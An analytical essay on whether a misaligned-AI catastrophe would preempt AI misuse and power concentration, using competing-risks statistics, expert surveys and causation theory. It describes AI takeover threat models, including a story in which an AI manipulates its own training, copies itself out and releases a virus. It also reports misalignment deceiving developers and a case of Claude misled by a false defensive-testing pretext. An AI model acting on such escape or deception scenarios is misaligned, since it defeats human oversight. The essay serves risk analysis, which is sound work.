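# Why misaligned AI would preempt other AI catastrophes only if its own were fast, terminal and irreversible

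## The claim that misaligned AI would come first

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) usually distinguish three pathways to catastrophe. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Misuse* is people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. *Power concentration* is a person or small group using AI to gain control that others cannot check or remove. Some people who think misalignment is very hard to prevent give the other two pathways little weight, because they expect a misaligned AI to kill or disempower everyone before a terrorist or dictator can use AI to cause a catastrophe.

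The July 2026 Windows on Theory essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, gives a concrete example of each pathway. For misalignment, it retells a story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the story, an AI called Sable develops a drive to escape and take over. It manipulates its own training to strengthen that drive, gets copies of itself out of its developer's computers, and then makes a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become even more intelligent, and its robots and nanotechnology leave Earth uninhabitable.

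In the misuse case, many would-be bioterrorists may be able to get the equipment and materials for a weapon, but they lack the know-how, which a capable AI model could supply. In the power concentration case, a government orders AI systems to target its political opponents. Human tax inspectors who receive such an order can leak it, blow the whistle or resign. The AI systems would do none of these things, so a democracy would lose one of its checks. In both cases the AI does what somebody asks of it, whereas nobody asked for what Sable does, and much of the disagreement stems from that difference.

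*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. Soares defines it slightly more strictly in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Soares is president, thinks people still underestimate the gap between superintelligence and humans. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he compared it to the gap between an average person and a mouse or an ant, rather than the one between Einstein and an average person. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years.

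With these terms, the claim that misaligned AI would come first runs as follows:

1. Misaligned AI is likely. If developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will probably pursue goals nobody intended, with catastrophic results.
2. That catastrophe would come before any catastrophe from misuse or power concentration.
3. Once it had come, the other two could no longer happen.
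4. So misuse and power concentration deserve little weight when people decide which AI risks to work on.

Steps 2 and 3 together describe *preemption*, in which one catastrophe happens first and thereby prevents another that would otherwise have happened. Step 1 alone does not establish step 4, because a person could think misaligned AI almost certain and still expect an engineered pandemic five years earlier. The argument also does not assume that misuse would be mild or rare without preemption. A proponent can grant that someone would eventually use AI to kill millions, but argue that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would happen first and prevent it.

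### Alexander and Dr. Evil

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) is an early statement of the view. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander wrote it for his blog, Slate Star Codex, in response to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, wanted to make powerful AI available to everyone so that no single company or person could use it to dominate. When the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs used by many people would restrain the occasional bad actor.

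Alexander thought both sides of this exchange were arguing about who would use a superintelligence, as though it were a microwave oven, and had skipped the question of whether anyone could control it. If Dr. Evil did manage to use one, he wrote, the correct response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any usable level of control over the first superintelligence, by anybody, was more than people had a right to expect.

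Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters who race to build AI. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral is not malicious, but does not worry about that risk and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the safety work is quicker. Open publication increases this advantage, since Dr. Amoral can download and switch on whatever Dr. Good discovers. In Alexander's parable for OpenAI's plan, the elites of the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but that usually blows up the hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake, and they post the instructions to every household.

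The ranking of pathways therefore had a practical use from the start. Openness would protect against power concentration but, on Alexander's account, increase the danger of misalignment. Anyone who gives little weight to power concentration will therefore oppose openness, as Alexander did. Part of his reason was severity, not timing. He could imagine Google taking over the world and disliked the idea, but he did not think it was comparable to the probable destruction of the human race. He also argued that Dr. Evil needs an AI that obeys, which is a separate argument from the one about who gets there first.

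Alexander said explicitly that the ranking holds only under certain conditions. If AI moves slowly from below human level to above it, he wrote, there will probably be many AIs of roughly equal power, and people will be able to adjust them until they cooperate. In that case "we have to worry about who controls those AIs", and OpenAI's model makes good sense. His dismissal of Dr. Evil therefore assumes that AI won't develop this way.

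One is a fast takeoff, which he called a "hard takeoff". On Slate Star Codex, he imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and begun to build a ring around the sun. He gave two main reasons to take this seriously. First, evolution needed some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons, so most of the differences in intelligence that matter in practice may lie within a narrow band. Second, the limits on human intelligence seem to be accidents of biology, such as the width of the birth canal, that do not apply to computers. Once programmers have the basic principles, they might be able to go further by adding more simulated neurons. A fast takeoff would leave little time between the first useful AI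 and the point at which nobody controls the AIs.

The other assumption is that control is hard. Google Maps has a simple job and millions of users have tested it for years, but Alexander pointed out that it still sometimes directs people off a cliff. Google then patches it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not have to accept a patch and might act to prevent it. The two assumptions reinforce each other, because a quick path from cow-level to superhuman AI leaves little opportunity to find out whether good behaviour at the lower level continues at the higher one.

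Alexander is more open about this in a differently worded copy of the essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. There he calls hard takeoff and control problems "two assumptions that a lot of people think make sense", and says he believes AI will become superhuman quickly and in a way that is hard to control without preparation. In both versions he also concedes that if AIs could outgrow the US military in a very short time while remaining well-behaved, then "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". Misuse and power concentration would therefore be concerns again in a fast takeoff without the control problem. Alexander barely discusses the remaining combination, a slow takeoff of AI that is hard to control, although it is the one in which all three pathways could plausibly be open for years.

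Half of Alexander's marker for a hard takeoff has since come true, though nobody has started building the ring around the sun. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof did not come a month after cow-level AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), mathematicians had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, and OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis on October 6. People still interpret the Riemann proof in opposite ways. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky, who regards it as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI that people had named in advance. The article also raises the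 possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

### The present form of the view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, spent two decades on the technical side of alignment and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI sets out its general case in *The Problem*, which it first posted in February 2025.

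The argument is roughly as follows. AI will not stay at human level for long. AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human, and AI that can do research can work on improving AI. A system able to carry out long and difficult projects will in effect pursue goals persistently, since it has to keep finding ways around obstacles. Current training methods shape a system's behavior but don't let developers choose or check its underlying goals, so those goals will very likely be wrong. More resources and more control are useful for almost any wrong goal, and people are in the way of both. MIRI compares the contest to one against a nation of brilliant scientists thinking at ten thousand times human speed. If such a system built self-replicating machinery, the waste and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

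MIRI concludes from this that extinction is the default outcome unless governments step in. Its research leadership puts the probability "upward of 90%" in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response. That figure assumes the world carries on as it is, so it is not a forecast of what will happen. Other estimates from the same institute measure different things. Soares told an interviewer in October 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). Bourgon said on Clearer Thinking that his estimate varies with his mood, from about 25% on an optimistic day to 75% or more on a bad one.

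The argument in *The Problem* descends directly from Alexander's "declare victory". On this account, it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds artificial superintelligence (ASI). The builder of an ordinary technology has it and can use it to gain an advantage, but with superintelligence, as MIRI puts it, "the ASI has you". On this view, there is therefore no point in making sure that the right people build it before the wrong ones.

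That strongly supports step 1 of the numbered argument, and also step 3, because humans could not misuse AI after going extinct. Step 2 has less support. *The Problem* gives reasons to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI, but it does not compare when superintelligence would arrive with when weaker systems might help someone start a pandemic or hold on to power illegally. A Lawfare review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book identified the same gap. The reviewer thought the book's case depended on three questions it does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

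Not everyone at MIRI draws step 4 in full, either. MIRI's premises could lead someone to dismiss the other pathways entirely, but its chief executive, Bourgon, stops short of that. He describes a "hierarchy of challenges", the first of which is whether anyone can give an AI the objectives they want it to have and verify the result. Only someone who has managed that needs to ask which objectives to choose, and who should decide what a superintelligence does. On this view, power concentration is a real problem that people face after solving an earlier one. He treats misuse as a more immediate concern. In the same Clearer Thinking conversation, he proposed that the United States and China agree not to openly release models with dangerous hacking abilities, partly for its own sake and partly as practice for a larger treaty.

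### Pathways that do not exclude one another

The essay on Windows on Theory arranges the risks differently. Its writer asks what could have happened if, some years from now, the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, and lists several families of scenario: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, and a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian states. These are "non-mutually-exclusive", so more than one can happen, and none depends on another being averted first.

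The writer does not think the Sable scenario is likely. He finds *AI 2027* more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. In that scenario, each generation of AI helps to build and align the next until a badly misaligned one deceives its makers. He considers even this less likely than he once did. The failures he sees in current models arise from how they pursue their assigned tasks. They follow the wording of an instruction but not its intent, or break a common-sense rule to finish the task, but they do not secretly work toward unrelated goals. He does not rule out such scheming in more capable systems, and expects warning signs if it emerges.

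If things go badly, he guesses it will be through a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist group then uses it for a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. Rumours spread about how powerful these models are becoming, and China then begins a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. In this scenario, misuse and power concentration both do damage well before any AI could take over.

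The writer on Windows on Theory faces the same policy trade-off as Alexander did eleven years earlier, but leans the other way. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted holders may reduce misuse, but it gives those few more power over everyone else, and he is wary of limiting access or competition because of hypothetical risks. He does not dispute that a sufficiently sudden and total AI takeover would make the other dangers irrelevant, but he thinks such a takeover improbable and expects other kinds of trouble as AI develops. Someone who shares MIRI's view of how hard alignment is will not be persuaded by his estimate of the chance of takeover, but still has to address the other trouble he expects.

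That person needs a more specific claim than step 1, and the wording of steps 2 and 3 obscures part of it. For misaligned AI to preempt the other pathways, its catastrophe has to come early and quickly enough that nobody causes one of the others first. It has to be *terminal*, leaving no person or group able to cause them afterwards. And it has to be *irreversible*, meaning that control never returns to people who might then misuse AI or seize power with it.

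## What it takes for one catastrophe to cut off another

Medical statisticians call two events *competing risks* when whichever happens first prevents the other. Death from heart disease and death from cancer are competing risks, because a patient who dies of heart disease at 60 cannot die of cancer at 70. A broken leg doesn't compete with death from cancer, however common or painful broken legs may be, because the patient can still die of cancer later.

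In some cases only one of the two events prevents the other. Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, calls these *semi-competing risks* and gives the example of death and serious infection after cancer treatment. Death rules out a later infection, but an infected patient can still die. Most versions of the AI argument are one-sided in this way. Human extinction would rule out later misuse, whereas a pandemic that killed fifty million people would leave a misaligned AI about as able to take over as before. Power concentration could be different, since a dictator with lasting control over all AI development might be able to stop anyone from ever building a misaligned system.

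Whether an event counts as terminal can depend on the purpose of the analysis. Kim classes a relapse as terminal because it shows that the treatment failed, even if the patient then responds to a new one. That makes sense for judging the treatment, but the patient can still die of something else. Similarly, an AI takeover could count as terminal in an analysis of whether alignment worked, yet leave people alive who could cause other catastrophes.

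The *hazard* of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Its *cumulative incidence* is the chance that it happens by a given date and before any competing event. Analysts who ignore the competing event get a larger number. Kim illustrates this with 81 patients who had an intensive form of bone-marrow transplant. The usual survival method put the three-year chance of dying from the treatment at 58% and of relapse at 50%. These add up to 108%, even though Kim counts no patient under both outcomes and some patients had neither. The total is too high because the method treats patients killed by the treatment as if they had left the study and might still relapse. The corrected figures were 50% for death from the treatment and 30% for relapse.

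### A worked example

Let A be a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and B a catastrophe from another pathway, such as misuse. Suppose that A has a hazard of a = 0.20 a year, B has a hazard of b = 0.05 a year, and both stay constant for T = 10 years. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either hazard. A hazard of 0.20 means that A has about an 18% chance of happening in each year, if it has not happened already.

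If A were impossible, the chance of B within ten years would be 1 − e^(−bT), which is 39%.

Now suppose that A is possible, and that it permanently prevents B. B then has to happen while neither event has happened yet. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(a+b)t). Multiplying this by b gives the rate at which B comes first at that moment, and adding up over all the moments from 0 to T gives

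P(B first within T) = b/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)T)).

The same method works when hazards change over time, although the sum rarely has such a simple answer. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients, gives the general version.

The bracket in the formula is the chance that A or B happens within ten years, here 92%. The fraction is B's share of the total hazard, here one fifth. Multiplying them gives B an 18% chance of coming first. A has a 73% chance of coming first, and there is an 8% chance that neither happens.

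So even complete preemption, by a hazard four times as large, only cuts the chance of B from 39% to 18%. The reason is that A takes five years to arrive on average, and B can happen at any time until it does. How much protection A gives therefore depends heavily on the period in question:

| Period | Chance of B if A is impossible | Chance of B if A permanently prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 4% |
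| 5 years | 22% | 14% |
| 10 years | 39% | 18% |
| 30 years | 78% | 20% |

Preemption hardly matters over one year. Over thirty years it removes about three quarters of the risk of B, but the cumulative chance of B never falls over time and levels off at 20%, its share of the total hazard. Getting that chance down to 5% over ten years would require a misalignment hazard of 0.95 a year, nineteen times that of B. There would then be a 61% chance of a misalignment catastrophe in the first year alone.

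The formula also creates a problem for anyone who uses preemption to set priorities, because progress on alignment raises the chance that B comes first. If alignment research halves the misalignment hazard, to 0.10, that chance rises from 18% to 26%, although nothing about misuse has changed. If alignment research succeeds completely, the chance rises to 39%. Kim describes the same problem in medicine. Patients who received cord blood transplants developed a certain chronic complication less often than patients who received another kind of transplant, which could make cord blood look protective. Part of the reason was that many of the cord blood patients had died of something else first.

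### What a 90% estimate does

There is a simpler route to a low number for misuse, and it needs no hazards at all. A and B cannot both come first, so

P(B first) ≤ 1 − P(A first).

Someone who is 90% sure that a misaligned AI catastrophe will come first can give all other pathways combined at most a 10% chance of coming first. This holds regardless of how fast takeoff is or how many terrorists want a pathogen. In the worked example, A has a 73% chance of coming first, so the limit is 27%. A's hazard would have to rise to about 0.48 a year for its chance to reach 90%, and B's chance would then fall to about 9%.

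This explains much of how pessimists rank the pathways. The estimate of 90% or more from MIRI's research leadership leaves at most 10% for all the other pathways. At that level, the ranking depends mostly on how hard pessimists think alignment is and how capable they expect AI to become, and little on which catastrophe they expect first. With Bourgon's optimistic estimate of 25%, the same inequality allows the other pathways up to 75%. Two people could therefore agree about timing and about what a takeover would do, and still rank misuse very differently.

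But the inequality is about A coming *first*, whereas a 90% estimate of extinction is usually an estimate that A happens *at some point*. The two are the same only if B would prevent A. In the worked example of the semi-competing version, where B leaves A's hazard unchanged, A has an 86% chance of happening within ten years. B still has an 18% chance of coming first, which is more than the remaining 14%, because the 13% of cases in which B happens and A follows it within the ten years count toward both figures.

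### Why nobody can observe the chance of B alone

The 39% figure applies to a world in which misaligned AI cannot cause a catastrophe. If it can cause one in the actual world, we cannot observe the figure directly. Statisticians have the same difficulty with patients, since nobody can observe when a man who died of heart disease would have died of cancer.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, distinguishes "crude" probabilities, which describe what happens when all the causes of death are present, from "net" probabilities, which describe what would happen if only one were. Experiments can reveal the crude probabilities, but Tsiatis proved that these do not determine the net ones without a further assumption. The usual assumption is that the causes are independent, meaning that the time at which one would strike carries no information about the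 time at which another would. He also proved that a model with independent causes can fit any set of crude probabilities perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the causes are independent.

In one of Tsiatis's invented examples, two causes of death are dependent. If only the first cause existed, an animal would have a 37% chance of surviving to age ten (in arbitrary units). With one of the settings Tsiatis used, an analyst with perfect crude data who assumed independence would calculate that chance as 14%.

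The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose we knew that A comes first in 73% of cases, B in 18% and neither in 8%. The chance of B alone has to be at least 18%, since removing A would not prevent the cases where B came first. It could be as high as 92%, if B would have followed within the ten years in every case where A came first. Both the 39% and the conclusion that preemption halves the risk come from assuming that A and B are independent.

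A and B may not be independent, and their correlation could be negative or positive. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI that does what its users intend will also do it for malicious users. If so, the worlds where misaligned AI strikes first tend to be ones where AI would have been a poor tool for misuse. B alone would then be below 39%, and preemption would be preventing less than it seems to. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the same two philosophers, argues that a race between countries to build AI would increase several catastrophic risks at once. Such a race would bring A and B forward together. Misuse would then be close behind in more of the worlds where misaligned AI strikes first, and preemption would be preventing more of it than it seems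 to.

Analysts can avoid this problem by not asking about B alone. *The versatility of multi-state models for the analysis of longitudinal data* recommends that biostatisticians work with the hazards people actually face rather than hypothetical dates of death. Someone who only wants to estimate the probability of a misuse catastrophe can do the same. But the claim that misaligned AI *preempts* misuse depends on what would otherwise have happened, so anyone who makes it has to ask about B alone.

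### What researchers have estimated

The best-known survey is a poor check on these numbers because its question treated the pathways as competing explanations. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 responded. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible.

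Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI. In "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, training accidentally makes many AIs power-seeking, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence over the future. The other two scenarios were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI. There was also an option for other scenarios.

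The median answers for the five named scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Though the medians for the named scenarios were close, respondents disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave "Superintelligence" 5% or less and another quarter gave it 20% or more, and every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or above. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%.

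Scott Alexander, whose 2015 essay had dismissed the Dr. Evil scenario, expected misuse and war to rate higher in the survey. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, he pointed out that even if the more speculative scenarios are entirely correct, people could use AI to kill everyone before the world reaches them. Misuse would then preempt misalignment. He also reported that the respondents' median estimate for any AI catastrophe of this kind was about 10%. At that level, the inequality from the earlier discussion of 90% estimates barely limits how likely the other pathways can be.

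The survey cannot show how many respondents reasoned about preemption, because the answers are shares of a fixed total. If one scenario's share goes up, the combined share of the others has to go down. Somebody who believed the worked example would assign 80% to misalignment and 20% to misuse, their shares of the total hazard. So would somebody who thought both hazards were ten times smaller. Without the hazard from misaligned AI, the first person would give misuse a 39% chance within ten years, and the second would give it 5%. Clarke and his co-authors nearly raised this problem when they reported that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. They suggested that some may simply have come to expect other scenarios to happen first. Clarke later added that the scenarios overlap, which makes the shares even harder to interpret.

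These answers are more than six years old and are best read as a record of what the field thought before today's AI models existed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts gave each of 24 AI risks its own probability instead of dividing a fixed total among them. The survey had three rounds, and the experts saw one another's reasons between rounds. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if the world carries on as usual. Those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%, so they could not be shares of a single total.

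The five risks the experts rated most severe included AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. They did not include AI pursuing its own goals, although the top-rated category, dangerous capabilities, includes harm from misaligned systems. These ratings seem to count against giving misuse little weight, but they address only part of the argument. An event counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That would leave billions of people able to cause another, so most of these catastrophes would not prevent each other.

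The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The institute did not divide the 10% between misalignment and misuse. None of the three surveys included a question about how likely a misuse catastrophe would be if misaligned AI could not cause a catastrophe first. That estimate would show how much preemption lowers the chance of a misuse catastrophe.

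### Backup causes

Philosophers have studied preemption because it is a problem for a natural theory of causation, on which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two kinds that David Lewis, the theory's best-known defender, distinguished. In *early preemption*, the backup cause's path to the effect stops before the main cause produces the effect. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. In *late preemption*, the backup is still on its way when the main cause produces the effect. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's gets there. In both cases the effect would have happened without the cause that produced it.

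The distinction shows what "first" must mean for AI catastrophes. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to make a pathogen and releases it in March. The pathogen spreads without symptoms, nobody can stop it, and it will kill a billion people, starting in September. In June, a misaligned AI takes over.

If the AI kills everyone in June, that is late preemption, because the pathogen is already on its way but nobody is left for it to kill by September. Early preemption would require the AI to take control sooner, for example in January, and shut the group out of its laboratory before it could release the pathogen.

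If the AI instead takes over in June, leaves people alive and does nothing about the pathogen, it preempts none of the deaths. The takeover comes before all of them, and afterwards nobody can start a new misuse catastrophe, but a billion people still die from the one that started in March. Preemption therefore depends on whether misaligned AI acts before the other catastrophe's *point of no return*, the moment after which people can no longer prevent it, even if it is not yet visible. For the pathogen, that moment is the release or shortly after. A later takeover preempts the deaths only if the AI kills the victims before the disease does, or stops the disease.

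Late preemption also has an odd implication for how much prevention is worth. In *Causation As Influence*, Lewis (2000) answers the objection that nothing causes anyone's death, since everyone dies eventually. He replies that the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died anyway, but would have died a different death if he hadn't been hanged. Likewise, the misaligned AI would cause everyone's death in June, but stopping it and doing nothing else would give a billion of those people about three more months.

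### Three arguments that resemble preemption

A misaligned AI catastrophe preempts another catastrophe only if the other would have happened had people prevented the AI one. This condition separates preemption from other reasons for putting misalignment first, and it is stricter than asking which catastrophe came first. In the worked example, A comes first in 73% of cases. That total is made up of 21% in which B would have happened later within the ten years and 52% in which it would not have, so there was nothing to preempt.

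Two outcomes *exclude* each other when one needs a condition that the other rules out. Alexander's remark that Dr. Evil needs an AI that obeys him is an argument of this kind. Preventing the misaligned catastrophe helps Dr. Evil only if people do it by making the AI obedient, rather than by never building it. The argument does not depend on timing, so evidence that misuse is possible earlier than takeover does not count against it as it does against preemption.

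A catastrophe does not become less likely because another would be worse. Someone can agree with Alexander that a Google takeover would be far less bad than extinction and still think it quite likely. The difference in severity is a good reason to spend more on reducing each percentage point of extinction risk, but it leaves the chance of B at 39%.

Lewis reserves the term *overdetermination* for cases in which two causes would each have been enough and nothing singles out one of them as the actual cause. For example, a state's biological weapon and a misaligned AI's attack on the food supply might each be enough to kill everyone, and both take effect in the same month. Preventing only the AI's attack would then save nobody. Neither cause makes the other less likely, so overdetermination is no reason to neglect misuse. If anything, it shows that work on one pathway can be wasted without work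 on the other. Overdetermination also differs from a catastrophe that needs both misaligned AI and human misuse, which removing either one would prevent.

People often use several of these arguments together, and each may be sound, but different evidence bears on each. A convincing case that AI-assisted pandemics are possible now should lead someone who relies on preemption to reconsider their ranking, while someone who relies on severity could accept it without changing theirs.

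### Where the three conditions come from

A diagram of the worked example has three boxes. The world starts in the first, where neither catastrophe has happened, and arrows lead from there to A and to B. *Competing risks and the clinical community* uses the same diagram for patients and calls the two outcomes *absorbing* states, because nothing leaves them. This is obviously true of a patient who has died, but it is an assumption about a world in which a misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe, and the halving of B's chance depends on that assumption.

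An arrow from A to B would mean that someone could still misuse AI or seize power with it after the misaligned AI's catastrophe. If that arrow were as strong as the original arrow to B, with a hazard of 0.05 a year, A would offer no protection against B, and the probability of B would return to 39%. Leaving the arrow out means assuming that A is terminal.

An arrow from A back to the starting box would mean that people regain control. They might then face all three pathways again, perhaps with more capable AI than before. A catastrophe could be terminal for a while and still be reversible, for instance if an AI held complete control for five years and then lost it. Leaving out the arrow means assuming that A is irreversible.

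The remaining condition is that the arrow from the starting box to A must be strong enough, early enough, for the world to reach A before B's point of no return. Two of the example's assumptions favor preemption. It assumes that the misaligned AI's catastrophe is instantaneous, although people could still release a pathogen during a takeover that lasted months or years. It also assumes that both hazards begin on the same day. If AI can help someone make a pathogen several years before any AI is able to take over, misuse could cause a catastrophe in those years that no later takeover could prevent.

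## How early and how quickly misaligned AI would have to act

People who expect misaligned AI to cause the first catastrophe usually also expect a fast takeoff, but "fast" can mean three things here. The catastrophe is *early* if it happens before misuse or power concentration causes one. It is *quick* if little time passes between the AI's first hostile act and the point when nobody can act against it or cause another catastrophe. It is *sudden* if AI goes from fairly harmless to able to take over without a long period when it is dangerous mainly in human hands.

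A catastrophe can have one of these properties without the others. In a sudden scenario that the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls the Flash Economy, several AI systems become superintelligent within a few months and then run the world's industries. In the first year most people do very well, with free housing and food. By the second year the factories are too well defended for anyone to shut down, but people die out only later, as the systems use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. That takeover isn't quick, and somebody could release a pathogen while it was under way. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, describes a case that is quick but not sudden. AI systems improve gradually over years and behave well because that keeps them running. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, automated systems fail one after another and people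 lose control.

To preempt other AI catastrophes, a takeover by misaligned AI only has to happen before them. Quick and sudden takeovers matter because they are more likely to come first. A takeover next year would be too late to preempt a pandemic that starts next month, but a takeover in 2060 would be early enough if nobody could use AI to cause a catastrophe before 2070.

Passing the point of no return early is also not enough for misaligned AI to preempt other AI catastrophes. Suppose that by the end of year 2 people depend so heavily on misaligned AI systems that they can no longer prevent a takeover, but the systems wait until year 6 to act. A terrorist would still have four years to use AI for an attack.

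### Adding dates to the worked example

In the worked example, B, the misuse catastrophe, had an 18% chance within ten years if A, the misalignment catastrophe, permanently prevented it, and 39% if A was impossible. Both hazards began on the first day. Suppose instead that no AI can take over during the first four years, and that A's hazard is 0.20 a year after that, as before. B has an 18% chance of happening in those four years. In the other 82% of cases, both hazards run for the remaining six years, and B has a 16% chance of coming first. In total, B's chance is

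18% + 82% × 16% = 31%.

For a delay of d years, the general formula is

P(B first within T) = 1 − e^(−bd) + e^(−bd) × b/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)(T−d))).

The same formula covers a takeover that can begin on the first day but takes d years to complete, provided that people can still cause B until then. In both cases, the result depends on when A begins to prevent B.

| Delay before a takeover is possible, or time it takes | Chance of B within ten years |
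|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 3 months | 19% |
| 1 year | 22% |
| 2 years | 25% |
| 4 years | 31% |
| A never happens | 39% |

A takeover that lasts three months therefore gives almost as much protection against B as one that lasts an afternoon. Whether everyone dies on the same day may affect people's ability to fight back, but preemption does not require that speed. A delay of years matters much more. With a four-year delay, preemption lowers the chance of B by about 8 percentage points instead of 21.

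At the other extreme, suppose a terminal takeover is certain to happen at the end of year 1. B then has only one year in which to happen, so its chance is 5%. Someone would need a number like that to set misuse aside, but it depends on the date of the takeover as well as its certainty. Someone equally certain of a takeover at the end of year 10 should still give B its full 39% chance.

The delay must also affect A alone to weaken preemption. If nobody could use AI to cause B during the first four years either, B's chance within ten years would be 16%, slightly lower than in the original example. A slow takeoff is therefore compatible with preemption. Preemption becomes less likely if there is a long gap between AI good enough for catastrophic misuse or a coup and AI good enough for a takeover.

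### Which catastrophes need weaker AI

There are good reasons to expect that AI could help a government hold power permanently before a misaligned AI could take over. A government could use AI to read everyone's messages, recognise faces, direct armed drones and do much of the work of an internal security service. None of this obviously requires superintelligence, or even AI that can do every job a person can. A misaligned AI would need many of the same abilities, and would also have to hide its intentions from its developers, acquire money and machines, and overcome governments with AI systems of their own. A dictator would need less from AI because he already has police, an army and a budget.

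Similarly, AI that can break into a hospital's computers is useful to a criminal even if it could not survive everybody's attempts to switch it off afterwards. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 the company reported a spying campaign against about thirty targets, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had divided the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. They got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

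So by 2025 people were already using AI for serious crimes, and no AI had taken over anything. Neither case was a catastrophe, though. They help show when the hazard of misuse begins, but they give little indication of how often AI will help somebody kill millions.

The argument from the order of capabilities is limited because a catastrophe may also need people willing to cause it. Weaker AI may be enough for a police state, but the people who would have to approve, pay for and operate one may refuse. In the worked example, a four-year gap is dangerous because B has a hazard of 0.05 throughout. If almost nobody with the means wanted to cause B, the gap could last for decades and do little harm. But the last year of the gap may be worse than the first, because AI that is nearly capable of a takeover would probably be more useful to a terrorist than AI that has only just become useful.

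### Coups

The most detailed work on power concentration suggests that the gap could be short in the most extreme cases. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two co-authors at the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help from others, who can refuse, like the tax inspectors in the Windows on Theory example. It argues that if AI replaced soldiers and officials, a handful of people, or even one, could stage a coup in an established democracy.

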